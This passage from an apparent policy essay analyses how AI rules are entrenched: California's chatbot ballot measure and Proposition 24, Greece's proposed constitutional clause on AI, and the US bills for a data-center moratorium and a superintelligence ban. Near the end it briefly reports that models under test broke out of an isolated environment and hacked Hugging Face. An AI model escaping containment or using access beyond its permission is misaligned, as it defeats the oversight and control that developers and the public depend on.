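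These motives are compatible, and OpenAI's later behavior does not clearly show which ones it had. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom on 28 August in strong support of SB 1119, although that bill had no lock and was in some ways stricter. A company that cared only about freezing the rules would have had less reason to support it. But the bill was about to pass, and OpenAI could still lobby over its details. Gizmodo discussed reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had contacted Newsom before the vote. It is unclear whether this changed the text, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly that week.

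The requirement to go back to the voters also favors whoever can pay for a campaign. In 2020 Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and Instacart spent $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted them from a state law that would have given their drivers full employment benefits. The legislature could amend it only with the votes of seven eighths of each chamber, or 35 senators and 70 Assembly members. Common Sense started its own campaign with $1 million in pledges. If the chatbot measure had passed and both sides had later wanted to change it, the companies could far more easily have afforded a new initiative. A rule that formally treats everyone the same can therefore constrain advocates more than the industry.

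### Proposition 24 and the lower threshold

California already has an initiative that guards against weakening but does not require a supermajority to amend it. In 2018 the property developer Alastair Mactaggart withdrew a privacy initiative when the legislature passed the California Consumer Privacy Act, an ordinary statute. Companies then lobbied to narrow the new law. Mactaggart returned to the ballot in 2020 with Proposition 24, the California Privacy Rights Act, which 56 percent of voters approved.

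Legislators can amend Proposition 24 by a simple majority in each chamber, with the governor's signature, if the change is consistent with the act's purpose and furthers it. Under the act's statement of purpose, amendments may not weaken consumer privacy, although lawmakers should also consider the effect on business and innovation.

| Law | To strengthen it | To weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1119, an ordinary statute | 21 senators, 41 Assembly members and the governor | The same |
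| Proposition 24 | 21 senators, 41 Assembly members and the governor | A popular vote |
| Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, as proposed | 27 senators, 54 Assembly members and the governor | A popular vote |
| An initiative with no amendment clause | A popular vote | A popular vote |

Proposition 24 comes close to the protected minimum that Amador and colleagues' model suggests. The chatbot measure would have protected the minimum equally well but made it harder to add further protections.

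The legislature has used this power several times to extend the privacy act. In 2023 it added immigration status to the list of sensitive information. In 2024 it added data about a person's brain activity, and confirmed that the act covers personal information in AI systems that can reproduce it. In 2025 it required web browsers to offer a setting that tells sites not to sell or share the user's data. These changes show that lawmakers can keep an initiative up to date when the threshold is low, including for technology that its drafters did not have in mind. Some of the changes might have won two thirds anyway, so the lower threshold was not necessarily needed.

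Proposition 24 created a privacy agency and required it to write regulations giving people rights over businesses' use of automated decision-making, including a right to opt out. The agency's early drafts included tools that played a large part in a human decision. After objections from businesses, some legislators and Newsom, the agency narrowed the rules to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. The state approved the rules in September 2025, and businesses must comply with them from January 2027.

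Critics can call this a retreat and supporters a sensible correction of rules that would have covered ordinary software, but it happened without any amendment to the initiative. Voters had protected the text from the legislature but left an important part of its meaning to an agency, so the pressure shifted to the agency. The chatbot measure would have been open to the same kind of change, since it left the standards for auditors and audits to the attorney general.

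### Voters and their representatives

An initiative is a strange case of precommitment because the voters who pass it give up very little. They can repeal it by the same simple majority at a later election, and on Elster's criteria, an act that leaves all the actor's options open is not self-binding. The initiative instead restricts legislators, who act for the voters and have no independent claim to overrule them, much as an employer might tell a manager not to sell the building without asking first.

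This makes the lock easier to justify than one legislature's attempt to bind the next. Waldron's objection has less force when opponents need only a simple majority of votes to undo the law, but it still has some. The voters of 2036 will mostly express their views on chatbots by choosing legislators, and under the proposed lock, a new legislative majority might not have been enough to change the law. To change it themselves, voters would have had to gather several hundred thousand signatures or wait for the legislature to put a change on the ballot. That is a real burden for a later majority, especially on an issue that few people base their votes on.

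Kis's comparison of procedures also counts against locking in details. Most voters would have had little time to study how a 13-page measure defined severe harm, whereas legislative committees could hear witnesses and amend the definition, as they did with SB 1119. But lobbyists can put more pressure on 120 legislators and a governor than on millions of voters. A purpose clause is a reasonable safeguard for voters who expect their representatives to give in to that pressure. They need a two-thirds rule against strengthening only if they expect legislators to be tempted to overregulate, and neither sponsor argued that to the public.

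Newsom's 2025 veto looks more like disagreement about the first bill than a lapse by the representatives. Common Sense saw it as surrender to lobbying, but Newsom gave a reason for it, promised to work on a new bill the following year, and signed one eleven months later. The tempted legislature in the worked model would have kept postponing.

The initiative may have helped produce that result. Steyer told KQED that he was interested in whatever combination of strategies would put protections into law, and the legislature borrowed the measure's framework. When sponsors threaten to pass a law that legislators could not easily change, legislators have a strong reason to pass their own version, which they can amend later. Mactaggart's first privacy initiative worked the same way in 2018, but two years later he decided that a statute without protection from amendment was not enough.

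## Greece's proposed constitutional clause on AI

OpenAI and Common Sense Media wanted to protect 13 pages of detailed rules from California's legislature. The Greek government wants to put one sentence about AI into the national constitution, where it would be much harder to change. *Greece, birthplace of democracy, seeks to put humanity ahead of AI*, a May 2026 Associated Press report in The Star, translates part of the sentence as "Artificial intelligence shall serve the freedom of the individual and the prosperity of society". The rest calls for mitigating AI's risks and realising its advantages.

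The clause is not yet law. The current parliament has sent it to the next one, which Greeks will elect in 2027, and 180 of that parliament's 300 members will have to vote for it.

### One sentence in a package of 33 articles

The conservative prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, announced a broad constitutional revision in February 2026, and his party, New Democracy, submitted its proposals in June. Papadopoulos (2026) reports in *Greek prime minister pushes for constitutional reform* that they covered 33 articles. The AI clause would become Article 5B. Other proposals would expand postal voting, allow private universities, require a balanced budget and make it easier to dismiss civil servants.

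Mitsotakis presented the revision as a way to look after "the world that will host our children". Evripidis Stylianidis, who leads the revision for the government in parliament, called the changes a long-term guardrail on the use of AI.

The opposition has attacked the package and the government's record more than the clause. In May The Press Project, a left-leaning Greek news site, collected the parties' reactions, none of which mentioned AI. The centre-left party PASOK said that Mitsotakis had already violated what he was promising to revise, and the smaller New Left spoke of the "constitutionalisation of neoliberalism". Mareta (2026), in *Greece is revising its constitution*, similarly charges that New Democracy is writing its own political programme into the constitution with the help of independents from the far right. This charge fits the balanced-budget rule well, and Hohnerlein would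 also leave such a rule to ordinary politics. It is less convincing for the AI clause, which almost any party could govern under.

### Two parliaments and two thresholds

Article 110 of the constitution requires two successive parliaments to vote on an amendment. At least 50 members must propose it. The first parliament then votes twice, at least a month apart, on which provisions to revise, and after a general election the new parliament decides on the revision. If at least 180 members (three fifths) of the first parliament voted in favour, the second needs 151 votes to pass the revision. If between 151 and 179 did, the second needs 180.

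| Votes in favour in the first parliament | Votes needed in the next parliament | Members who can block it there |
|---|---|---|
| 180 or more | 151 | 150 |
| 151 to 179 | 180 | 121 |
| 150 or fewer | The proposal fails | None needed |

Every amendment therefore needs three fifths of one parliament and an absolute majority of the other, but the order determines who holds the veto. If 180 members of the first parliament approve a proposal, the opposition there has given up its veto, and a party that wins 151 seats at the election can complete the amendment alone. If between 151 and 179 approve it, the government can still send the proposal to the next parliament without other parties' help, but any 121 members there can block it. A minority in the first parliament that withholds its votes from a proposal with 151 supporters can therefore only pass the veto to a minority in the next one.

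The Greek opposition chose to keep the AI clause below 180 votes. In the final vote on 16 September, 161 members voted for the clause, 95 voted against and 37 voted "present", as Skai.gr's *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση* (2026) reports. Members who voted "present" declined to take a position for the time being, but because the thresholds count the whole chamber, their votes had the same effect as a "no". PASOK voted "present" on the articles it thinks need revising, and the other opposition parties voted against the proposals, according to Μανούρα (2026), in *Συνταγματική Αναθεώρηση*.

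If 19 of those 37 members had voted yes, the next parliament could have adopted the clause with 151 votes, and New Democracy might have had that many by itself. PASOK therefore had a good reason to withhold its support even if it liked the idea, since voting yes would have let the winner of the election decide alone.

On these figures, the clause seems to have a fair chance. If the next parliament had the same members, and everyone who voted "present" changed to yes, the clause would get 198 votes. By contrast, 134 members opposed a single six-year term for the president, enough to block that proposal. But the next parliament may look quite different. In September Mitsotakis was trying to regain support in the polls, according to The Straits Times' *Greek PM rules out snap elections after unveiling tax cuts, wage hikes* (2026). By 5 December the government had narrowed the election date to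 16 May or 13 June, according to Ευαγγελοδήμου's *Κλείδωσαν οι ημερομηνίες των εκλογών* (2026).

### Does the election supply consent?

Waldron objected that the side that wins first locks out the side that may win later. The Greek procedure partly answers this objection, because the 161 members who voted yes in September have not bound anybody. If the clause passes, the majority that makes it binding will be at least 180 members elected about a year after the government published the text. Mitsotakis has said he will make the revision a central commitment of his campaign. A government that expects to lose cannot use this procedure to restrict its successor, because the next parliament must agree. The wait also gives any panic time to pass, which is the remedy Waldron preferred.

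Even so, voters will have only an indirect say. They will be choosing a government, with taxes, wages and scandals in mind, and cannot vote separately on the AI clause, as Irish voters can on a constitutional amendment. Seat counts also overstate public agreement, because Greek electoral law gives the largest party extra seats. New Democracy won 158 seats in June 2023 with about 41 percent of the vote, so 180 members might represent well under 60 percent of voters.

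The larger difficulty is that the election takes place before the clause is adopted, so the voters consulted are those of 2027, who would be doing the binding. Voters in 2047 who wanted to remove the clause would need the approval of two successive parliaments, and Article 110 bars any new revision for five years after the last one. Suppose that 170 members, or 57 percent, favour repeal both before and after an election. Their proposal would pass the first parliament but fail in the second, where it would need 180 votes. The voters of 2047 would then be in the position that Waldron objected to, however fairly an earlier generation had adopted the clause.

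### What the clause would leave to judges

The proposed clause, Article 5B, would take very few decisions away from later majorities. A parliament could still ban facial recognition or install more cameras, and it could license AI models or leave developers alone. In either debate, both sides could cite the clause, one for its reference to risks and the other for its reference to advantages.

The clause would probably rule out a policy that openly put AI development ahead of people's interests, but hardly anyone proposes one. Its requirement that AI serve people might also be an obstacle for a future majority that believed some AI systems deserve protection for their own sake.

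Small differences in wording could matter in court. In the Associated Press translation, AI's advantages must be "fully realised", a phrase that a company could use to argue against almost any ban. The Greek text that Skai.gr printed in September has no word for "fully" and calls only for making use of the advantages.

Judges would have to work out most of the rest. As written, the clause places the duty on artificial intelligence, which cannot be sued or fined, so a court would first have to decide whether it binds parliament, government departments or private companies. The court would then have to decide what happens when freedom and prosperity conflict, as they might if a tax office caught more evasion by having an AI system monitor everybody's spending. Waldron's objection that general language leaves judges to enforce their own opinions applies to nearly every word of the clause.

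Existing articles are more definite, as Constitute Project's *Greece's Constitution of 1975 with Amendments through 2019* shows. Article 9A gives everyone a right to protection from the collection and use of their personal data, and requires an independent authority to ensure it. Article 5A gives everyone a right to participate in the "Information Society" and obliges the state to make access easier. Both articles specify who has the right and who must act. Article 2, which cannot be amended under Article 110, makes respect for "the value of the human being" a primary obligation of the state, so a court would hardly need Article 5B to stop a degrading use of AI.

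Another proposal in the May package could change which judges decide whether a law is constitutional. At present any Greek court can refuse to apply a law that it finds unconstitutional. Under the proposed Article 100, the president, the cabinet or parliament could ask a special court of nine judges to review a bill after parliament passed it but before it became law. If the judges approved the bill, their decision would bind the other courts. For example, if they approved a law in 2028 that let software assess benefit claims, someone who discovered three years later that the software discriminated might be unable to bring a constitutional challenge to the law in any court. Early review would give the government certainty, but the judges would rule before anyone had seen how the system worked in practice.

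### A more exact clause

Konstantinos Komaitis warns against vague wording in an essay for the Greek newspaper To Vima. Komaitis, a fellow at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, thinks constitutions exist to distribute and limit power, and that AI belongs in one only because it has become a way of exercising power. When software influences who receives benefits or whom the police investigate, people may face decisions they cannot understand or appeal. Private companies build many of these systems, often outside Greece or even the European Union, which makes it harder for elected officials to control them.

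Komaitis concludes that simply mentioning AI would be a symbolic gesture, and proposes five enforceable obligations:

- People must be able to challenge decisions that AI has influenced.
- Humans must remain legally and politically responsible for automated decisions.
- Independent bodies must be able to audit the systems that governments use.
- The state must act to prevent algorithmic bias.
- Automation must not override human judgement in life-altering decisions.

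By this standard, the government's proposed sentence is mostly symbolic. Komaitis's list would do more, and most of it would be easier to justify to a later majority that disagreed. A right to challenge an official decision protects people whichever party governs, so it is the kind of content Hohnerlein thinks a constitution may entrench.

The last obligation is more doubtful. If AI systems came to judge asylum claims more accurately and fairly than officials do, a later majority might reasonably want to give them the final decision, but the constitution would forbid it. Someone could still defend the obligation by arguing that people are entitled to have another person decide their fate, but that moral view is contested, and entrenching it would bind people who reject it. The vague clause avoids this problem only by settling very little.

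Komaitis is mainly concerned with how governments use AI, and his list would do little about a company that trained a dangerous model. The government's reference to mitigating risks is broad enough to include that danger, but it does not require any specific action.

### Perez's four weaknesses

The legal scholar Oren Perez doubts that constitutions are the best instrument for problems that successive generations must work on together. In *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (2022), Perez includes AI safety among these problems, along with climate change and asteroid impacts. Each generation is tempted to leave the burden to the next.

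Unlike Ulysses, he wants commitments because people may refuse to make a sacrifice now if they expect later governments to abandon the effort. Suppose, using numbers from the worked model, that a safety programme costs 6 today and brings a benefit of 10, but only if the next government continues it. Ignoring discounting, the programme is worth starting only if the chance of continuation is above 60 percent. A credible commitment could raise that chance from 50 to 80 percent and make the programme worthwhile, even if nobody involved is weak-willed. This argument applies to long projects that are useless when half finished, but it does little to support commitment to a rule that brings benefits every year.

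Perez recognises that such commitments conflict with the ideal of letting each generation make its own choices. He also sees four weaknesses in constitutional entrenchment, which lead him to look for commitment devices outside constitutions. He wrote four years before the Greek proposal, so the application of his points to it below is this report's own.

The first weakness Perez identifies is that entrenchment depends on scarce political capital. Mitsotakis has had to spread his across 33 articles at once, and he dropped a plan to stop members of parliament from serving as ministers when his own party objected. The AI clause has needed relatively little, with 95 votes against it, mainly because it requires so little of anyone. A clause that required licences for powerful models, or gave people Komaitis's right to challenge decisions, would have created more opponents, and 121 would be enough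 to defeat it.

He also warns that a constitution does not fully protect against later change. Formally, the Greek clause would be well protected, since removing it would take votes in two parliaments, including a three-fifths majority in one of them. But a majority could abandon AI safety without removing the clause. It could repeal every AI statute and argue that the market mitigates the risks well enough, and the text would give a court little basis to disagree. That makes the clause nearly useless for Perez's purpose, because nobody would trust it enough to make a large sacrifice today.

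The clause's most serious weakness is that a national constitution is badly suited to problems that cross borders. Article 5B could govern how Greek authorities and businesses use AI, but it could not stop a company in California or China from training a dangerous system. Stylianidis made a similar point when he told state radio that "many issues today are defined at the international level". The clause might have some indirect effect if courts read it as requiring Greek ministers to press for safety rules in the European Union. EU law is a stronger commitment than the Greek constitution because the Greek parliament cannot repeal it alone. Greek voters who disagree with an EU law are also in a weaker position, because they have to persuade other countries as well.

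Finally, Perez suggests that constitutional entrenchment may be unsuitable for digital risks such as those from AI. Enforcement is a greater problem here than outdated wording. The Greek sentence names no technology, so unlike a fixed computing threshold, it could remain accurate for decades. But courts act when somebody brings a case, often years after the event, while a developer can release a new model to millions of people in a day. Somebody has to test such systems and be able to act quickly, and the clause does not create or fund a body to do this. Parliament could set up an agency by ordinary statute without waiting for the election, although the next majority could then abolish it.

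## A US moratorium that lasts until Congress passes further laws

Legislators can also try to protect a rule in an ordinary statute rather than in the constitution. On 25 March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. It would halt the construction of AI data centers, the large computing sites where companies train and run their models. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the bill with him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The halt has no end date. It would continue until Congress had passed other laws that met a list of aims and one of those laws expressly ended it.

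The bill covers any site where a company develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers sites that can draw more than 20 megawatts and have either very high power per server rack or liquid cooling. Companies could keep using their existing centers but could not upgrade them. The bill would therefore slow the growth of computing power without stopping anyone from training or releasing a model.

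### Eight aims, one of them about safety

Section 3(b) lets construction resume only after "1 or more laws" ensure everything in the first column below. The last column gives examples of good-faith reasons a later majority might have to refuse. These examples are not from the bill.

| What later laws must ensure | Subject | A reason to refuse in good faith |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release | Mainly safety | Liability after release might protect people at lower cost |
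| Policies prevent job displacement by AI | Employment | Automation may be worth having if displaced workers get support |
| The public shares in AI companies' wealth | Distribution | Existing taxes may already share enough |
| New data centers do not raise consumers' energy bills | Prices | A small rise may be worth the local tax revenue |
| New data centers do not worsen climate change or harm the environment | Environment | Cuts elsewhere could make up for the emissions |
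| Affected communities can approve or reject a center | Local control | A local veto can block a project the whole country needs |
| Data centers receive no government subsidy | Public spending | A poor region may want to attract investment |
| Data centers create union jobs with strong labor standards | Labor | Non-union builders may deserve an equal chance at the work |

Only federal approval is mainly about safety, and its reviewers would also have to consider whether a product was effective and good for working families. A later majority could reject approval as a method, but few people would reject the goal of keeping AI from endangering humanity. The other seven aims are ordinary political questions, and Americans disagreed about unions, subsidies and the distribution of wealth long before AI data centers existed.

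If Congress created a strict licensing agency for AI in 2031 but declined to favor union builders, the bill would still delay construction, even though Congress had dealt with the danger to humanity. That Congress would resemble Waldron's Bridget more than Ulysses, because it would have no reason to expect to regret its view of labor law later.

Sanders could answer that the aims belong together. The bill's findings quote Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes humanity out. Someone who takes both seriously may see mass unemployment as a danger in its own right. A halt also gives Congress leverage, since companies that cannot build have a strong reason to support any legislation that would let them start again. This is a normal way to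 bargain, but it puts pressure on companies and reluctant legislators and does little to protect the bill's supporters from any temptation of their own.

The word "ensure" is also ambiguous. On a strict reading, Congress could never satisfy the list, because no law can guarantee that no data center will ever raise anybody's electricity bill. Almost any law that mentioned the eight aims would satisfy a loose one. The bill assigns nobody to choose between these readings. The energy secretary would publish quarterly reports on data centers and could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but could not declare the aims met. Congress would therefore have to decide whether its own laws met them, unless somebody sued.

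The moratorium ends when Congress passes the required laws, regardless of the evidence about AI. It would continue even if researchers proved that every existing model was safe. A weak law that mentioned every item on the list could end it while models remained dangerous. In the worked model, a rule that applied only when someone verified the benefit did better than a fixed rule, but the moratorium's condition requires verifying only that Congress has legislated.

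Section 4 would extend the same aims abroad by banning exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without laws "comparable" to those on the list. A country with strict AI testing but a different approach to labor or local planning might not qualify, depending on how strictly officials interpret "comparable". The termination clause covers only the construction halt, so the export ban would continue after the halt ended unless Congress repealed the ban separately. This part of the bill fits Seip's remark about binding others almost perfectly, because it would constrain foreign voters who have no vote on it.

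### What a later Congress must say

The American rule that one Congress cannot bind the next comes from English law. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that acts of Parliament that reduce the power of later parliaments do not bind them. *State Con Law Case of the Week*, by the lawyer Anthony Sanders (2021), recounts that Blackstone cited Cicero, who had pointed out that whoever repeals a law also repeals the clause forbidding its repeal. Chief Justice John Marshall adopted the principle for the United States in 1810, writing that one legislature "cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature".

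The Supreme Court has applied the rule against binding later legislatures to minor laws. An Ohio statute had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as its county's seat, but in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) the Court held that a later legislature could move the seat. *Legislative Entrenchment*, by the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2002), cites the case as an example of a legislature trying to entrench a policy directly instead of through a voting rule. The list of aims in S. 4214 is similar because it specifies what a later Congress's AI laws must achieve.

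An express-termination clause is less restrictive, because a later majority can still do what it likes if it says so expressly. The Supreme Court considered such a clause in *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955). The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, has rules on who may preside over hearings and provides that no later statute may change them "except to the extent that it does so expressly". Congress then passed a deportation law that conflicted with these rules but did not mention them. It let officers preside over hearings even though immigration officials supervised them. The Court still upheld the law, because its text and the debates in Congress made the intention clear. According to Bernard Bell's *Dead-Hand Control and “Magical Passwords”* in Notice & Comment, an early draft had contained the express words, but they were removed without explanation.

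Fifty years later, the Court avoided the question in *Lockhart v. United States*. James Lockhart had not repaid student loans from the 1980s, and the government began withholding part of his Social Security benefits. The Social Security Act protects benefits from creditors unless a later law expressly refers to that protection. All nine justices agreed that a 1996 law had done so, so they did not need to decide whether Congress could require the reference.

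Justice Antonin Scalia joined the opinion but wrote separately to say that Congress could not require later laws to refer expressly to the law they repeal. He dismissed such a reference as a "magical password". In his view, a legislature can make its will known however it chooses, including by repealing an old law through plain contradiction. Courts can consider an express-reference requirement when a later statute is unclear, because Congress presumably knows about the requirement, but they cannot use it to override a clear statute.

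Courts still disagree about whether Congress can dictate how later laws must be worded. In 2009 Congress required any later law that exempts records from the Freedom of Information Act to cite the relevant section of the act. A recurring provision in spending laws restricted the release of gun-tracing data without citing that section. In December 2020 one federal appeals court held that the provision therefore did not qualify as an exemption, over a dissent that called the citation requirement unconstitutional. Less than three weeks later another appeals court reached the opposite result, saying that Congress was not bound by its own citation rule.

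Bell thinks the requirement is a modest and useful burden. It leaves the simple majority in place and makes legislators notice the law they are about to limit. That seems right for S. 4214. If a thousand-page spending bill funded a new military data center without mentioning the moratorium, the clause would give a court a reason to hold that the moratorium still applied. A company seeking a quiet exemption would have to get the word "moratorium" into the text, where opponents could find it.

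But the clause cannot stop a later Congress from ignoring the list of aims. If Congress expressly repealed the moratorium without doing anything about wages or energy bills, a union might sue, arguing that the conditions had not been met. It would almost certainly lose, because the later law would clearly contradict the earlier one. Although it is called a moratorium, it is therefore legally an indefinite ban, with a statement of the terms on which its sponsors would be content to end it.

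### The argument for letting Congress bind itself

Posner and Vermeule think the rule against binding later legislatures should be dropped. Their example is a law that bans bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds majority to lift the ban. They argue that the drafters can apply the two-thirds requirement to the clause itself, so that a later simple majority can't repeal the clause first and then the ban. S. 4214 does not restrict its own repeal in this way.

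They give several reasons why a legislature might want this power. A lender will charge a government less interest if a later majority cannot easily refuse to repay. Members of Congress who agree that the country has too many military bases may each expect to fight for the one in their own district, so they may all gain from a procedure that is hard to reopen. Entrenchment can also burden successors less than other ways of influencing the future. A government that wants to show enemies it will stay strong could station troops abroad, at great cost to its successors, or pass a military budget that only a two-thirds vote can cut, which its successors might prefer.

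Their best argument compares the two-thirds rule with another way of keeping bicycles out of the park, which is to replace the smooth paths with gravel. A later majority that wanted cyclists would then have to pay for new paving. Nobody thinks the gravel is unconstitutional, though it frustrates that majority just as effectively as the rule does. They argue that all legislation shapes the choices of later legislatures, so opponents of entrenchment have to explain what makes a voting rule worse.

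One possible explanation is that the later majority can decide for itself whether the pleasure of cycling is worth the cost of paving. Under a two-thirds rule, a majority of 60 percent cannot escape the rule however much it spends, because it needs the agreement of people who think differently. The rule therefore gives a minority power over the majority, which gravel does not.

The gravel example helps the moratorium's supporters more than the two-thirds rule does, because data centers are also hard to undo. Once companies have built them, towns depend on the tax revenue, and owners with billions of dollars at stake lobby against limits on their use. A Congress that lets construction proceed therefore also restricts later Congresses, which could allow new data centers much more easily than they could remove existing ones. Opponents can reply that delay does lasting harm too if the industry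 moves abroad in the meantime, so either choice affects what later Congresses can do.

Catherine Fisk and the constitutional scholar Erwin Chemerinsky had already attacked entrenchment in a 1997 article on the Senate's rules for ending debate. As Posner and Vermeule quote them, they argued that an entrenched rule undermines popular sovereignty, makes legislators less accountable and obstructs the legislature's "inherent authority to adapt to current circumstances". Posner and Vermeule replied that the same objections would count against every constitution. In *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003), Chemerinsky and John Roberts, a law professor, answered Posner and Vermeule and defended the traditional rule.

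The comparison with constitutions leaves out how the rules are adopted. An amendment to the US Constitution normally needs two thirds of both houses of Congress and then three quarters of the states. Posner and Vermeule would let a bare majority pass a statute that only two thirds could repeal, so 51 senators could pass a law that 66 later senators could not undo. They say it begs the question to assume that only the amendment process may bind a legislature, and they expect Congress to bind its successors only when there is strong consensus. Seip's suspicion of parties that expect to lose power makes that expectation hard to rely on.

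They also leave open whether courts should enforce such a statute, though they think a later Congress that ignored it would be acting illegally. If courts did not enforce the statute, Congress would be both bound by it and responsible for enforcing it against itself.

Like Bell, they approve of requiring express repeal, calling it "eminently sensible". Levinson and Sachs (2015) describe as "uneasy" the broader case for policing formal entrenchment while leaving alone the many informal ways of making a policy last. Congress's own procedures are among the most effective of those informal ways, and they would protect the moratorium far more than its termination clause would.

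### The votes needed for repeal

With every seat full and every member voting, ending the moratorium would take the following votes.

| Step | Needed to end it | Enough to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Passing the House | 218 of 435 | 218 |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 | 41 |
| Passing the Senate | 51, or 50 and the vice president | 51, or 50 if the vice president does not break the tie |
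| Overriding a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | The president with 146 House members or 34 senators |

If 240 House members and 57 senators wanted to resume construction, they would fail because the Senate could not end debate. If 250 House members and 61 senators wanted it and the president did not, they would pass a bill but lack the votes to override a veto, by 40 in the House and six in the Senate. A determined minority can therefore keep the moratorium for years without any special clause.

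The moratorium's supporters would face the same obstacles at the start, including the need for 60 senators to end debate. A bare majority therefore could not impose a higher threshold on others, as it could under Posner and Vermeule's statute. But once the law was in force, it would survive even if its support fell from 60 senators to 41.

A law that fulfilled all eight aims would need the same number of votes as a one-sentence repeal, but those votes would be much harder to gather, since a senator who liked seven of the aims might vote no because of the eighth. A Congress that wanted construction to resume would be tempted to pass the repeal instead. The main deterrent would be embarrassment at having dropped the conditions.

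Congress tried something similar with the Gramm-Rudman Act of 1985, which set limits on the federal deficit and ordered automatic spending cuts if Congress exceeded them. Critics complained that the Act burdened later Congresses, but as Posner and Vermeule point out, a simple majority could raise the limits, and Congress did so several times.

The 60-vote threshold is not secure either, because it comes from the Senate's own rules. Another rule keeps those rules in force from one Congress to the next, which Posner and Vermeule called a classic entrenchment. But in 2013 and 2017 Senate majorities reinterpreted the rules to let 51 votes end debate on nominations, and a majority that cared enough about data centers could try the same for legislation. The budget process is already exempt from the threshold, although the Senate's rules exclude measures from that process if they have little to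 do with the budget.

Congress could also slow a repeal without raising the number of votes it needs. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013) lists rules that limit when members may introduce a bill or that require hearings first, and notes that nobody considers all such rules unconstitutional. For example, a chamber might refuse to vote on ending the moratorium until a committee had questioned independent testers of AI systems, which would work like the inquiry and second vote in the worked model. But when Congress writes such procedures into statutes, it usually adds that either house may change them on its own.

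A president might not need Congress to end the moratorium in practice. S. 4214 sets no fines or prison terms, and its enforcement depends mostly on the energy secretary. A secretary who never inspected a building site or withheld a permit could let construction continue while the law remained in force, at least until someone persuaded a court to intervene.

### Who would declare AI safe enough

The findings of S. 4214 cite the Future of Life Institute's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which sets a very different kind of condition. The statement, which has more than 71,000 signatures, calls for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build such systems safely and keep them under control, and until the idea also had "strong public buy-in".

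Both conditions are closer to what a worried person would want to know than a list of labor and energy policies is. Requiring public support also partly answers Waldron's objection, because it gives the later public a say in when the ban ends. But "strong" support suggests more than a majority, so 55 percent might not be enough. Even if 80 percent of the public favored ending the ban, disagreement among scientists could still keep it in place.

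The declaration appoints nobody to judge whether either condition has been met. Scientists hold no formal vote to establish a consensus, and those who know most about the newest systems often work for the companies that want to build them. Polls could measure public support, but the results would depend on how the question was worded. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organizers' own polling found 64 percent agreement with the Statement and 5 percent support for the status quo. If the organizers also wrote the poll question that decided when to lift the ban, opponents would have good reason to distrust the result.

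One attempt to fill this gap is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. The paper describes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. The halt might last decades. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement and could admit other powerful states.

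The council could act on new evidence, and few governments would have to agree to a change. But if an American majority came to think superintelligence was safe, it would presumably need China's consent to relax the limits, or would have to leave the treaty. The public support that the Statement demands would also have to come through two governments, one of which does not hold competitive national elections. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement has serious drawbacks and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

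On 3 September 2026, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. MeriTalk reported that Sanders had introduced the bill that day, but *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, called it "forthcoming". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the full text was not yet public and that support for the bill was unclear.

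The bill described in Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was "up and running" and had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies that broke either restriction would face dissolution, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison.

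"Permanent" here means until Congress repeals the moratorium, which would take the votes set out above. The definition of superintelligence may matter more than the word "permanent". The summary counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. That bar is far lower than the Statement's, and an agency that read the definition strictly might find that models already on the market meet it. The summary gives enforcement to the new agency, with an expert board to advise it.

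The pause has the most practical end condition of these proposals, since anyone can see whether an agency has opened and published rules. The condition is also neutral between strict and loose regulation. A president who disliked the pause could appoint an agency head who issued minimal rules within a month. A president who liked it could prolong the "temporary" pause by leaving posts empty and delaying the rules. A Senate majority could also prolong it by refusing to confirm the agency head, as could Congress by withholding money. None of these steps would require a vote to extend the pause.

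| Measure | What ends the restriction | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| S. 4214 | Laws that meet eight aims, one of which ends the halt expressly | Congress and the president |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and strong public support | Nobody named |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | A judgment that development can proceed safely | A council led by the United States and China |
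| Ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Only repeal | Congress and the president |
| Pause on advanced AI (Sanders and Casar) | A working agency with rules and model reviews | In practice the agency, and those who staff and fund it |

Sanders's office cited recent incidents at AI companies as reasons for the Sanders and Casar bill. In July OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta had reported incidents of their own. An opponent could object that Congress would be binding itself in a moment of alarm, whereas precommitment is usually described as a calm majority restraining an excited one. Alarm over the Hugging Face incident does not explain Sanders's position, because he had proposed the data center moratorium four months before it was disclosed. The escape from a test environment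 is also real evidence about whether companies can control their systems.

### Laws that wait for a trigger

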